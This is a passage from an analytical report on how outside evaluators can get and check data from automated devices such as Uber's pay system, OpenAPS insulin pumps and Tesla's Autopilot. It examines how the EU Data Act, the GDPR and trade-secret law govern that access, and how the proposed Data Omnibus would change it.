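The "original fare" column also changed its meaning. Until February 2022, it showed the price the passenger paid. Then the numbers stopped matching what passengers had paid, and the commission charges disappeared from the payments file. The researchers noticed the change because the commission had previously always come to exactly 20 or 25 per cent. It coincided with Uber's partial compliance with a Supreme Court ruling that its drivers were workers. About a year later, the column showed the passenger's price again, which drivers and customers confirmed. The researchers left the affected year out of their analysis of Uber's share.

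The same change may have affected another of their findings. To measure whether pay had become less predictable, they trained models on one year's trips to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, then tested them on another year's trips. They scored the models with R², where 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing the average, and a negative number means worse than that. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but a model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips.

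Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pricing made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful, but their own table gives some reason to doubt this. A model trained on data from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and models trained on any single year from 2016 to 2020 scored between 0.63 and 0.83 on trips from 2024. If dynamic pricing had made the old patterns worthless, these models should have failed too. The worst failure involved data from 2022, when the fare column had its other meaning. If that column was among the variables, some of the apparent unpredictability could come from the labelling rather than the pricing.

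The method is also laborious. Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or bring in lawyers before companies answered, and the researchers advise others to find a specialist partner first. With a device, a GDPR request can fail earlier, over whether the company can identify the requester's data. When Binns and two other researchers examined Apple's voice assistant Siri in 2018, Apple stored recordings under a random identifier and maintained that it could not match them to the person requesting them.

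### Insulin data that patients donated

People with diabetes have collected far more data about a device that makes decisions, the automated insulin delivery system. It combines a glucose sensor, a pump and software that adjusts the dose every few minutes. In the mid-2010s some patients built their own by connecting commercial sensors and pumps to free software called OpenAPS. Many uploaded their records to personal websites and later donated copies to a shared collection for researchers. They didn't need to make a legal request for the data because it passed through software they controlled.

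In 2019 Andreas Melmer and colleagues published an analysis of about 19,500 days of glucose readings from 80 of these users. Their glucose was in the target range of 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre 77.5 per cent of the time. For 34 of the users, the analysis also included readings from before they started using OpenAPS, and their time in range had risen by about nine percentage points.

The study had no control group, and people who build their own medical device and donate the results are probably unusually attentive patients. But a randomised trial of open-source insulin delivery in New Zealand, published in 2022 with 97 participants, found an advantage of 14 percentage points over pumps without automation. The trial therefore supported the direction of the earlier finding from donated records. Both studies are several years old, and neither can be used to judge the algorithms in today's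 commercial pumps.

These results describe the patients' glucose, which depends on meals, exercise and personal settings as well as on the software, so they reveal little about how the software chose a dose. The underlying logs are more informative. OpenAPS records the dose it recommends, the glucose it predicts and a short explanation of the recommendation, and it separately records what it had the pump do. Since the code is public, a researcher can rerun a logged decision and compare the result with the original. The maker of a commercial pump could withhold the predictions and explanations as derived data, and usually keeps the code secret.

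### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike the Uber and diabetes researchers, the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* had a second copy of the records, kept somewhere else, and it contradicted what Tesla had told them.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

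A Tesla normally records such a crash in detail. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car's computer packs the data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla. The company can turn the snapshot into a video of what the car's systems were detecting, processing and commanding.

The plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla supplied video from the front camera and diagnostic logs, but maintained that the car had never sent a complete snapshot. It had searched its servers using the number of the car's Autopilot computer and an identifier for the trip, and found nothing. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computer units from the Florida Highway Patrol. After a joint inspection that October, Tesla produced more log data but still no snapshot. The plaintiffs'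 experts then recovered the whole snapshot from the same hardware and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted that the file had been on its servers all along.

FlowingData (2025), quoting the *Washington Post*, reports that a hacker known as greentheonly opened a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's contents. Within minutes he found the key data, which was marked for deletion.

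The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had hidden the file, but in April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that it had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She called its failure negligent. She refused to decide the case against Tesla as a punishment but ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the snapshot. Intent matters less to an evaluator than to a court, because a careless search can leave the same gap in the data as a dishonest one.

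The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted. The car detected a stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning of them and never applied the emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot aborted with a visual alert but gave no cause. The plaintiffs maintained that log data showed the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, a distance the car would cover in just under four seconds at McGee's speed of 62 miles per hour. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* describes a video the hacker made from the recovered data, which shows the system plotting a path straight through the parked Tahoe.

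This is a strong claim about what happened, but the cause remained in dispute. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, and 66 seconds before the crash the car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking. One of the plaintiffs' experts acknowledged that he had never firmly concluded that the emergency brakes should have engaged. So even a nearly complete record of the last seconds did not establish why the car failed to stop for something it had detected.

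In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The damages came to about $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive, and the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla maintains that McGee alone was to blame and that the car was not defective. It has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also supports Tesla, and its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

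### Checking a record that the company supplied

The consumer group would not have a court's powers or, usually, a wrecked car to take apart. If a carmaker sent it a year of automatic braking records from the volunteers' cars and some were missing, the file would look just like one from cars that braked less often.

The easiest way to check whether a file is complete is to add up the distances it records and compare the total with the car's odometer. If the odometer advanced by 12,000 kilometres and the file covers 11,000, the group knows that something is missing, but not whether it matters. If the records are numbered, gaps in the numbering also suggest missing data.

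To find missing events, the group needs a record that the manufacturer did not make. It could give some volunteers a dashcam, a small camera pointed at the pedals and an app that logs the phone's motion sensor. Suppose these show 50 automatic brakings, and the manufacturer's file for the same drives lists 90, including 45 of the 50. (These figures are invented.) The file then contains 90 per cent of the events the group could check, with a margin of error from about 78 to 97 per cent. If the two records miss events independently of each other, the group can also estimate the total:

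total ≈ (events in the file × events on camera) / events in both = 90 × 50 / 45 = 100

Ecologists count fish in a lake in the same way. But the two records probably don't miss events independently, since both can easily miss very light braking, and the true total would then be higher than the estimate. The file would also be a poor basis for a safety study, despite being 90 per cent complete, if the five brakings missing from it were the most violent.

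The group could also trigger the brakes on a test track and check whether every event appears in the file. If it triggers 20 braking events and finds all 20, the manufacturer could still be losing up to about 14 per cent of such events, at a 95 per cent confidence level. The test might also miss losses that happen elsewhere, such as on a mountain road with no mobile signal.

The driver can request her data under Article 4, and the group can request it under Article 5. A difference between the answers would reveal a problem, but matching answers could still be wrong, because both may come from the same database and share its mistakes. Tesla searched under two different identifiers and missed the snapshot both times.

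A copy on the device is better evidence, as the Tesla case showed. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman explains that a crashed Tesla sends the company some of its operating data, including whether Autopilot was on. In Europe, a company that receives such data counts as its holder under the Data Act, so the driver could request at least the sensor readings and compare them with whatever remains in the car. The driver would have to act quickly, because devices overwrite their storage, and might need an expert to read it. The manufacturer's software writes both copies, so the comparison would miss an error that appears in both, such as automatic braking wrongly recorded as the driver's.

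Cryptography can help show whether anyone has altered a record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. If the car calculated a hash as it recorded each event and gave it to the owner at once, she could later show whether the file had changed. Without this feature, the group can ask for a continuous feed, store a hash of each day's data, and request the same period again some months later. Any difference would need explaining, though it might be an innocent correction. The stored hashes would also protect the group if the manufacturer accused it of editing the data.

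Neither method would have caught the wrong label on Uber's fare column, because the column was probably an accurate copy of what Uber's system contained. To find a wrong label, the group has to check that the columns are consistent with each other. In the braking case, the car slowed from 120 to 70 km/h in two seconds, a deceleration of 6.9 metres per second squared. If the acceleration column shows 0.7, the figures are probably in multiples of gravity, even if the heading gives a different unit. For a pump, the logged doses should roughly match the insulin that has left the reservoir, minus what the patient used to fill the tubing.

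The group can run an experiment to find out what an ambiguous label means. For "activation status", it could switch emergency braking off and on in a parked car, then trigger the braking on the track, and see which of these changes the column. It should repeat the test after every software update, because the meaning of Uber's column changed twice without an announcement the researchers could rely on.

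### A proposed limit on access requests

A GDPR access request can provide a second copy of some of the records, along with inferences about a person that the Data Act does not cover. The Data Omnibus would make such requests easier to refuse.

At present a person does not have to give a reason for requesting their data. In October 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist. A company can refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has to prove that the request is. Under the European Commission's proposal, it could also refuse, or charge a fee, if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request is excessive. The explanatory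 text adds that overly broad and undifferentiated requests should count as excessive.

The Austrian privacy group noyb objected that an employer could then reject a worker's request for a record of his hours for a pay dispute, and that journalists and researchers would face the same difficulty. The Uber drivers' requests were very similar to the worker's. The drivers wanted to know how much they earned per hour, they asked for all their data, and an organisation that campaigns for them filed the requests.

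The change may not end such studies. The proposal refers to abuse, so a court could decide that an ordinary research purpose does not justify refusing a request. Drivers could also argue that finding out how a company uses their data to set their pay is itself a matter of data protection. But the company would make the first decision, and each of 258 drivers might have to challenge it separately, so a study could run out of money long before a court ruled.

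The proposed change would not apply to a repeat of the Uber study in Britain, which has had its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. The EU may also reword the proposal before it becomes law. If it passes as proposed, a car's owner could still request the car's data under the Data Act without giving a reason, but a passenger or a ride-hailing driver who is not a user of the device could not.

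## When a manufacturer may withhold data as a trade secret

A carmaker can't make an owner justify her request for her car's data, but it can claim that some of the data is a trade secret. According to recital 31 of the EU's Data Act, refusing access solely because data is secret would "subvert the intended effects" of the law. The manufacturer must first try to share the data on confidential terms, and may refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances. If an object label is derived data, the Act doesn't cover it, and the manufacturer can withhold it without claiming that it is secret.

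### What counts as a trade secret

The Data Act takes its definition of a trade secret from Directive (EU) 2016/943, the EU's trade secrets law, which sets three conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The company that controls it must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unlike with patents, no office registers or examines trade secrets. A company decides for itself that it has one, and nobody tests the claim until there is a dispute.

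A single sensor reading, such as the brake pressure in one car at one moment, will rarely qualify as a trade secret. A garage may be able to read it through the diagnostic port, and a competitor would gain nothing from it. A year of readings from 500 cars is more likely to qualify, because the Directive also protects a collection that is not generally known "as a body", even if every item in it is trivial, and a rival might use the collection to improve its own brakes. But if the carmaker shows owners the same readings in an app, it will struggle to prove that it tried to keep them secret.

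A single entry in an action log is usually not a secret, since everyone in the car notices when it brakes by itself. But a long log can reveal how the engineers tuned the system. Suppose the software brakes whenever the time to collision falls below 1.4 seconds (an invented threshold). The log doesn't list that number, but if the car never braked above 1.5 seconds and always braked below 1.3, anyone with the log and the distances can work out the threshold to within a tenth of a second.

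The threshold itself is a good candidate for a trade secret, because the company may have spent years choosing it and a rival could save money by copying it. But the rival could also buy the car and measure the threshold on a test track. If this takes two days, the information is arguably "readily accessible". If the threshold changes with speed, light and road surface, and mapping it takes months, the information probably isn't readily accessible.

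A manufacturer does not need a trade secret claim to withhold model weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Companies guard these weights closely, and a competitor could use them immediately, but they are not product data because every car of a given model has the same weights and driving does not generate them. The same is true of a threshold that engineers wrote into the software. The status of weights that a thermostat adjusts to one household is less clear, since use does generate those numbers, though the manufacturer could call them derived data. Disputes under the Act are therefore likely to be about what logs reveal indirectly.

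Even a high rate of false braking might count as a trade secret. Under Recital 14 of the Directive, information is commercially valuable if its unlawful acquisition would probably harm the company's business or financial interests, and news of a fault could certainly harm them. A court might object that a trade secret's value should come from keeping it from competitors, not from customers, but the definition does not draw that distinction.

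### From label to refusal

Articles 4(6) to 4(8) set out the procedure for data that goes to the user. Articles 5(9) to 5(11) largely repeat it for data that goes to a third party.

| Step | What the data holder must do or show | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the secret | Name the data it considers secret, including in the metadata, before disclosing it | If a third party, ask only for secrets it strictly needs |
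| Agree on protection | Seek measures that are necessary and proportionate | Agree to the measures and put them in place |
| Withhold | Explain which measures the two sides failed to agree on, or which ones the recipient did not put in place | Nothing, unless it wants to challenge the decision |
| Suspend a supply that has begun | Explain which agreed measures the recipient neglected, or which secret it exposed | Correct the problem, or challenge the decision |
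| Refuse | Demonstrate that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the measures | Nothing, unless it wants to challenge the decision |

If a carmaker withholds data, suspends sharing or refuses a request for access, it must give its reasons in writing without undue delay. It must also notify the competent authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

To refuse a request, the data holder must show a concrete risk that disclosing the particular data would cause serious economic damage, which recital 31 describes as "serious and irreparable economic loss". Article 4(8) requires objective evidence on matters such as how well other countries enforce trade secret protection, how confidential the data is, and how unique and novel the product is. The data holder must decide case by case, so a standing policy of refusing all requests for braking data would not comply.

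Withholding is much easier to justify, because the data holder needs only a failed negotiation. HLC's *EU Digital Omnibus and Data Act* describes withholding as temporary, but the Act sets no time limit. A carmaker that wanted to keep its records could propose unreasonable measures, wait for the other side to reject them, and then withhold the data without proving that disclosure would harm it. The measures are supposed to be proportionate, but the recipient would have to start a dispute to get a ruling on whether they are.

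A third party also faces a test that the user does not. Under Article 5(9), it may receive trade secrets only as far as strictly necessary for the purpose it agreed with the user. The provision does not specify who must prove this, but in practice the recipient will have to justify its request, since only it knows how it plans to use each column of data. That is harder if the agreed purpose is vague. If volunteers sign up for "research on driver assistance", for example, the carmaker can object that hardly any specific record is strictly necessary. An owner could avoid the test by requesting the secret data herself, but the carmaker would probably make her agree not to pass it on.

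Carmakers buy many driver-assistance components from suppliers, so the trade secrets in a car's data may belong to a supplier, which can identify them in the records. But Article 4(8) allows a refusal only where the data holder is itself a trade secret holder and would itself suffer the damage. Read literally, this means a carmaker could not refuse a request on the ground that its camera supplier would lose money. Article 3(3) requires the provider of a related service to tell customers, before they sign up, whether the prospective data holder has trade secrets in the data and, if another company holds them, which one.

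### A university asks for records from 500 cars

Suppose a university wants a year of braking and camera-trigger records from 500 cars. A camera trigger is a rule that makes the car save a video clip, for instance when the driver brakes hard but the software has detected nothing ahead. Each trigger record gives the time and a code for the rule. The owners have authorised the university to file requests on their behalf, and they have agreed that the data will be used to find out how often, and in what conditions, the cars brake when there is no hazard.

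The carmaker has to identify which data is secret, so it can't mark the whole file as confidential. Suppose it marks only the trigger codes. It has a fair argument, because the codes show which situations its engineers consider difficult, and a rival could use them as a list of problems to work on. The carmaker should still send the times, speeds, brake pressures and pedal positions, which are not in dispute, without waiting for agreement on the codes.

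Next, the carmaker objects that the university does not strictly need the codes. The university probably doesn't need them to count false brakings, but it might need them to find out when false brakings happen, because a clip that the car saved one second before braking is a clue. The two sides could agree to replace each code with an arbitrary letter, always using the same letter for the same code. If the researchers found that false brakings often followed trigger F, they could ask what F means and leave the rest of the list secret.

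To protect the codes, the carmaker can reasonably ask for a confidentiality agreement, encrypted storage, and a list of the researchers who may open the file. It has no good reason to make all 500 owners sign the same agreement if the codes go only to the university. A demand to approve every publication would also be hard to defend, since the researchers can report a rate of false braking without revealing a code.

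The carmaker might also offer to keep the data on its own server. In recital 8, the lawmakers encourage technology that lets recipients send an algorithm to the data and get back only the results. This would protect the codes very well. But the university would have to rely on the company it is examining to run the analysis on complete records, and the researchers would find it harder to compare those records with dashcam footage or odometer readings. They could accept the arrangement for the codes and insist on their own copy of everything else.

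If the talks fail, the carmaker can withhold the codes. If they succeed and a researcher later leaks the list, it can suspend the supply. But it would have trouble justifying a refusal, because the university makes no cars and has accepted the measures, and a column of arbitrary letters is worth little to anyone. Sales might fall after the university published a high rate of false braking, but the finding would cause that damage, not the disclosure of the codes. The carmaker would have a better case for refusing if its camera system were the first of its kind and the university's laboratory also did contract research for a competitor.

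A manufacturer might also cite security. Recital 31 allows a data holder to mention a possible effect on cybersecurity when explaining a refusal. Article 4(2) separately allows contracts to restrict access that could undermine legally required security and seriously harm people's health, safety or security. Access to a log of past braking is unlikely to do that.

### Challenging the decision

The university can complain to the competent authority, which must decide "without undue delay" whether and on what conditions sharing should start or resume. The university and the carmaker can instead agree to refer the matter to a dispute settlement body. Either way, the university keeps the right to go to court.

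Of these, only the dispute settlement body has a fixed deadline, which is 90 days. It is also cheap for the university. Under Article 10, a data holder that loses pays the body's fees and the other side's reasonable expenses, whereas a recipient that loses does not have to reimburse the data holder unless it acted in bad faith. The procedure can't start without the carmaker's agreement, and these terms give the carmaker little reason to agree.

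Suppose the university files its requests on 1 March and negotiates until the carmaker withholds the codes on 1 May. If both sides go to a dispute settlement body at once, they should have a decision by 30 July. If the carmaker declines, the university complains to the authority. The Act gives the authority no deadline in days, but if it takes six months, it will decide by 1 November. The losing side can then challenge the decision in court, which could easily take another year. Courts can move faster in urgent cases, as the Berlin court did before the Hungarian elections, but a study of false braking would rarely be so urgent.

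The carmaker may delete the records before the authority decides. If it deletes trigger records after six months, even the newest ones from the time of the request will be gone by 1 September, two months before the decision. The Act does not expressly require a data holder to preserve disputed records. The university should therefore ask for preservation in its first letter, and ask the court for an order if the carmaker refuses.

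Directive (EU) 2020/1828, which the Data Act amended to cover its own rules, lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many consumers at once. Such an organisation could use one case to challenge a carmaker's repeated refusals, so 500 owners would not necessarily have to sue separately. A university could not bring such a case, and the procedure would not help a rental company, which is not a consumer.

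How well a complaint works depends on the authority that handles it. Many of Europe's largest carmakers are in Germany, where the responsible body is the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. Simmons & Simmons report that the German law designating it came into force only on 30 May 2026. By then the Data Act had applied for more than eight months, and German manufacturers had been required to notify refusals without a designated authority to notify. The agency can now investigate and impose penalties, and it is the central contact point for complaints, including those from other countries. In Member States that do not yet have a working authority, users must rely on the courts or on dispute settlement, which requires the manufacturer's consent.

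A manufacturer must notify the Federal Network Agency when it refuses to share data, but it doesn't need the agency's permission. It can withhold the codes the same day, and the university still has to complain if it wants a ruling. Notifications can help the agency spot patterns, such as one carmaker withholding braking data from every researcher who asks. According to Simmons & Simmons, several governments want to abolish the duty to notify refusals, which they consider "overly bureaucratic and burdensome". Researchers would then have to find one another and compare the responses they received to spot such patterns.

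The European Commission's *Commission launches Data Act legal helpdesk* describes a helpdesk that directly assists companies, public authorities and other organisations. Before paying a lawyer, the university could ask it about the procedure, including what a valid refusal has to contain.

### Who gets to see the secret

All these disputes are difficult in practice. The carmaker has to convince the university that disclosing the codes would cause serious damage, but it can't fully explain why without describing the codes, and the university has to argue about data it has never seen.

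The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with the same difficulty under the GDPR on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested she might not pay. She asked the agency for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" to which Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people in such cases. The agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret.

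The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. If a company believes the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally excluded access if it would endanger a business secret.

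Under the Data Act, the carmaker first decides whether to withhold the data, and it doesn't have to show its secret to anyone. An authority handling a complaint could still ask to see the trigger codes, and it would be strange to rule on the damage without them. But the Act doesn't describe such a procedure, whereas the Court has made it an obligation under the GDPR.

The ruling could help some device users directly, because recital 31 provides that the Data Act's exceptions do not limit a person's right of access under the GDPR. The ruling concerns decisions that a machine makes alone, using personal data, and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Emergency braking fits this description poorly, because it reacts to the road and only incidentally involves data about the driver. An insulin pump fits better, because it uses a patient's glucose readings to choose a dose, and the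 wrong dose can put her in hospital. Such a claim is not certain to succeed, but the argument is reasonable.

The Court held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, and suggested that it could be enough to tell the patient how far different data would have changed the result. A pump's manufacturer might answer that at a glucose level of 160 instead of 180, the pump would have given 0.9 units instead of 1.2 (invented figures). Such answers would also interest an evaluator, because a log of ordinary use does not contain them. Each answer would cover only one decision about one patient, so researchers would need many of them to describe how the pump behaves.

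### The dispute over the Data Omnibus

The Commission's pending Data Omnibus proposal could make refusals under the Data Act much easier by adding a second ground for them. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, a data holder could withhold its trade secrets if it demonstrated a high risk that entities outside the EU would unlawfully acquire, use or disclose them. The risk could also come from EU companies that such entities control, if they are subject to a jurisdiction with weaker protection than EU law. The data holder would not have to show serious economic damage.

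The argument for this change is that a secret can't be made secret again once it is out. If a rival in a country with weak courts obtains the trigger codes, a confidentiality agreement signed in the EU may not protect the manufacturer. HLC accepts that mandatory sharing can expose know-how in this way. The change would probably have little effect on a European university with no foreign partners. A university that worked with a laboratory outside the EU, or stored its data with a foreign-owned cloud company, might have to defend that arrangement before it received any data.

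Article 4(8) already addresses part of this risk, because one of its factors is whether trade secrets are enforceable in other countries. At present, a data holder can use that factor only to support a claim of serious damage. Under the proposal, it could be enough by itself to justify withholding data.

#### The Council

The member states disagreed so strongly that the presidency of the Council of the EU, then held by Cyprus, asked their ambassadors for guidance on Article 4(8). Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* lists Germany, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France among the countries that wanted stronger protection. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Czechia objected that the June text made the exemptions "widely applicable" and undermined the main principles of the Data Act. Like Czechia, the Netherlands, Belgium, Malta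 and Greece preferred an earlier version. Czechia's objection is the best argument against loosening the test, because the right of access depends on a manufacturer's goodwill if the manufacturer can refuse in ordinary cases.

In a note from the Council of the EU, the presidency defended its compromise as a balance between the protection of trade secrets and the need for enough good-quality data for innovation, "in particular AI development". Companies that want to train AI models on device data therefore share outside evaluators' interest in keeping refusals rare.

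Summaries of the successive drafts are easy to mistake for summaries of the final position. The text of 22 June kept the Commission's new ground for withholding data and, as Simmons & Simmons describe, included a request that the Commission issue guidance on how to demonstrate serious economic damage. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, written before the Council reached agreement, analyses a draft that went further by dropping the words "exceptional circumstances" and lowering the required probability of damage from "highly likely" to "likely".

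The second change could matter a good deal. The Act gives no figures, but if "likely" means more than 50 per cent and "highly likely" means something like 80 per cent, a carmaker with a 60 per cent chance of serious loss could refuse to share the data under the draft but not under the present law.

The ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 21 October they adopted a revised text with stronger protection for trade secrets, which was one of Germany's conditions. The June drafts are therefore out of date, and the Council has moved further towards the manufacturers' position since the presidency's earlier compromise.

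This was not enough to win Germany's vote. Among other things, Germany had wanted the Commission to study the effects of the changes first, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Two weeks earlier, Austria had complained about the lack of clear rules for requests that involve trade secrets. Its statement, APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026), says that future Commission guidelines would not provide legal certainty. That is a fair point, since guidelines do not bind courts and a company that follows them can still lose in court.

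#### The Parliament

Two committees of the Parliament want to move in the opposite direction. The legal affairs committee's draft opinion of June would delete the Commission's new ground for refusal. According to European Parliament (2026), refusal should remain "a measure of last resort", after technical, organisational and contractual safeguards. The reasoning is that safeguards address the actual risk, while "broad precautionary refusals" also block harmless requests. A university that keeps the codes on an encrypted server in Vienna poses a different risk from a foreign competitor, but a rule based on nationality or ownership could treat them alike.

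The internal market committee's draft is stricter still. Simmons & Simmons report that data holders could no longer rely on "generalised assumptions" about a country, an ownership structure, a technology provider or a type of recipient. They would have to identify a specific risk that no proportionate measure could address, and authorities would have to review every refusal in an expedited procedure. The faster review would help the university more than any change to the definition of damage, because the university might get an answer before the carmaker deleted the records.

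These drafts come from committees that do not lead on the proposal. The joint draft of the two lead committees does not mention trade secrets. Simmons & Simmons take this as a sign that the lead committees are content with the Commission's wording, but the rapporteurs may have left the subject to others. Rijo counts more than 1,000 parliamentary amendments to the whole proposal, so the Parliament's final position is hard to predict.

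#### Industry and its critics

Some industry groups consider even the Council's approach too weak. In a position paper, the Czech industry confederation SPCR (2026) calls for the Data Act to exclude trade secrets altogether, arguing that proving economic harm case by case creates legal uncertainty and undue burdens. This argument has some merit. A manufacturer has to predict the damage from a disclosure that has not happened, support the prediction with evidence, and repeat the process for the next request. A small company that makes one specialised sensor might have no lawyer to do this and only one valuable secret to protect.

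But an exclusion would let the data holder refuse access by labelling the data a trade secret. The definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover a large collection of ordinary sensor readings, so a carmaker could apply the label to the university's entire file. The university could still contest the label, but it could not offer safeguards in return for access, and the carmaker would not have to show that disclosure would harm anyone. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* probably would not prevent such a rule, because the Court was protecting people's access to data about themselves. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees that access but contains no similar right to data about a car's brake pressure.

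EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, opposes the Omnibus as a whole and argues that lawmakers are using simplification to disguise "a shift in power". That description seems accurate for trade secrets, at least for the Council's position, because users would find it harder to contest every step that is made easier for the data holder. The 2023 rules remain in force until the Council and the Parliament agree on a text, so a carmaker that refuses to share the trigger codes because the university has a partner on another continent must still demonstrate that serious economic damage is highly likely.

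## What recipients may do with the data: reverse engineering, auditing and publication

Suppose the carmaker agrees to the safeguards and sends the university a year of braking records from the 500 cars. The university wants to work out how the braking software behaves and publish the result. No article of the Data Act expressly permits or forbids this. Several recitals support the university, but the carmaker could answer each one by citing a limit.

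### Permissions and their limits

Under recital 30 of the EU Data Act, users "should be free to use the data for any lawful purpose", so the driver can count her car's false brakings without asking anyone. The university has less freedom, because Article 6(1) allows a third party to process data only for the purposes it agreed with the user. It must also erase the data when it no longer needs them for those purposes, unless the user lets it keep the non-personal part. Erasure could prevent another laboratory from checking the results, so the volunteers' agreement should cover publication and later checks as well as the study itself. The carmaker has no say in these purposes, which third parties should be able to pursue "without interference from the data holder" under recital 38.

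The lawmakers also expected some reverse engineering, which means examining a finished product to work out how it functions. According to recital 32, lawful purposes "could include reverse engineering" if it complies with the Act and other laws. The recital's examples are repairing a product, prolonging its life and providing aftermarket services. A safety audit is not among them, but the wording does not suggest that the list is complete, and finding out why a car brakes when it shouldn't is close to repair.

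The same recital explains the rule that neither users nor third parties may use the data to develop a connected product that competes with the one the data came from. Two products compete if buyers would treat them as substitutes, given their characteristics, price and intended use. A university that used the braking records to develop a delivery robot would probably not break this rule, because buyers would not treat the robot as a substitute for a car.

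The ban does not cover related services, so its effect on AI depends on where the software runs. If a thermostat's learning software runs inside the device, a rival may not use the records to build a similar thermostat, but if the software runs on the manufacturer's server, the ban does not stop the rival from using the same records to build a similar cloud service.

Research organisations and non-profits can receive data, but the Act does not exempt them from any of these limits. The European Commission describes the prohibited uses in Article 6(2) as a closed list, though, and neither auditing nor publishing is on it. Article 6(2) does prohibit passing data to others without a contract with the user, so the university should publish its results but not the records themselves, unless the volunteers have also agreed to the records being published.

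Trade secrets law helps the university only partly. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) lets people learn a trade secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product they lawfully possess. This covers a car that the university bought, but it fits the volunteers' records less well, because the university has their files but not their cars. For those records, the university could rely on Article 3(2) of the Directive, which treats learning a secret as lawful where EU law allows it, as the Data Act does. But the Directive leaves in place any limits that other laws set on using the secret, and Article 4(3) makes it unlawful to break them. If the university broke the Data Act's limits on using secret data, the carmaker could therefore sue it under trade secrets law as well.

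The limits in the Data Act also depend on how someone obtained the data.

| Limit | User who reads data directly from the device | User who requests data from the data holder | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for agreed purposes | Only if a contract says so | Only if a contract says so | Yes |
| No competing connected product | Only if a contract says so | Yes | Yes |
| No insights into the company's economic situation, assets and production methods | Only if a contract says so | Yes | Yes, for non-personal data |
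| No harm to the product's security | Only if a contract says so | Only if a contract says so | Yes |

An institute that buys a car with direct access to its data therefore starts with the most freedom. The European Commission confirms that the Act itself does not protect manufacturers in this situation, but they can add contract terms, such as a ban on building a competing product.

The ban on third parties deriving insights covers only non-personal data. A log of one volunteer's driving is often personal data, so the ban may not apply to much of what the university receives. But if the carmaker anonymises the records before sending them, the ban probably applies.

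### Contracts and security

A carmaker might try to forbid auditing in its terms of sale. Under Article 7(2), a term that takes away a user's rights under this part of the Act does not bind the user. However, Article 4(2) lets users and data holders agree to limit the use or sharing of data if that use or sharing could undermine security requirements that EU or national law sets for the product, resulting in a serious adverse effect on people's health, safety or security. This could cover a clause against publishing the messages that unlock a car remotely, but almost certainly not one against publishing how often the car brakes by itself, because that number would not help anyone attack a car. The user can challenge a clause like the one on braking data before the competent authority or a court.

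Article 6(2)(f) also forbids third parties to use the data in a way that has "an adverse impact on the security" of the product or service. This rule applies even without a contract, and the harm need not be serious. An attack manual would clearly break it, and a good safety study might come close to doing so. For example, if the university published the width of dark strip that makes the cars brake, a vandal could paint one on a motorway. The university could instead report that dark strips cause false braking and withhold the width until the carmaker has fixed the fault.

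Confidentiality agreements can also restrict auditing. Taylor Wessing's *Protecting trade secrets under the EU Data Act* lists "no-reverse-engineering commitments" among the safeguards the parties are expected to agree on before sharing secret data. The Directive allows contracts to forbid reverse engineering, though other laws can limit that freedom. Promising not to work out what the trigger codes mean would barely hinder the university's study, but a ban on reverse-engineering anything in the file could prevent it entirely. Since safeguards must be proportionate, the university has good grounds to insist on the narrower promise.

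### Is a trained model an "asset"?

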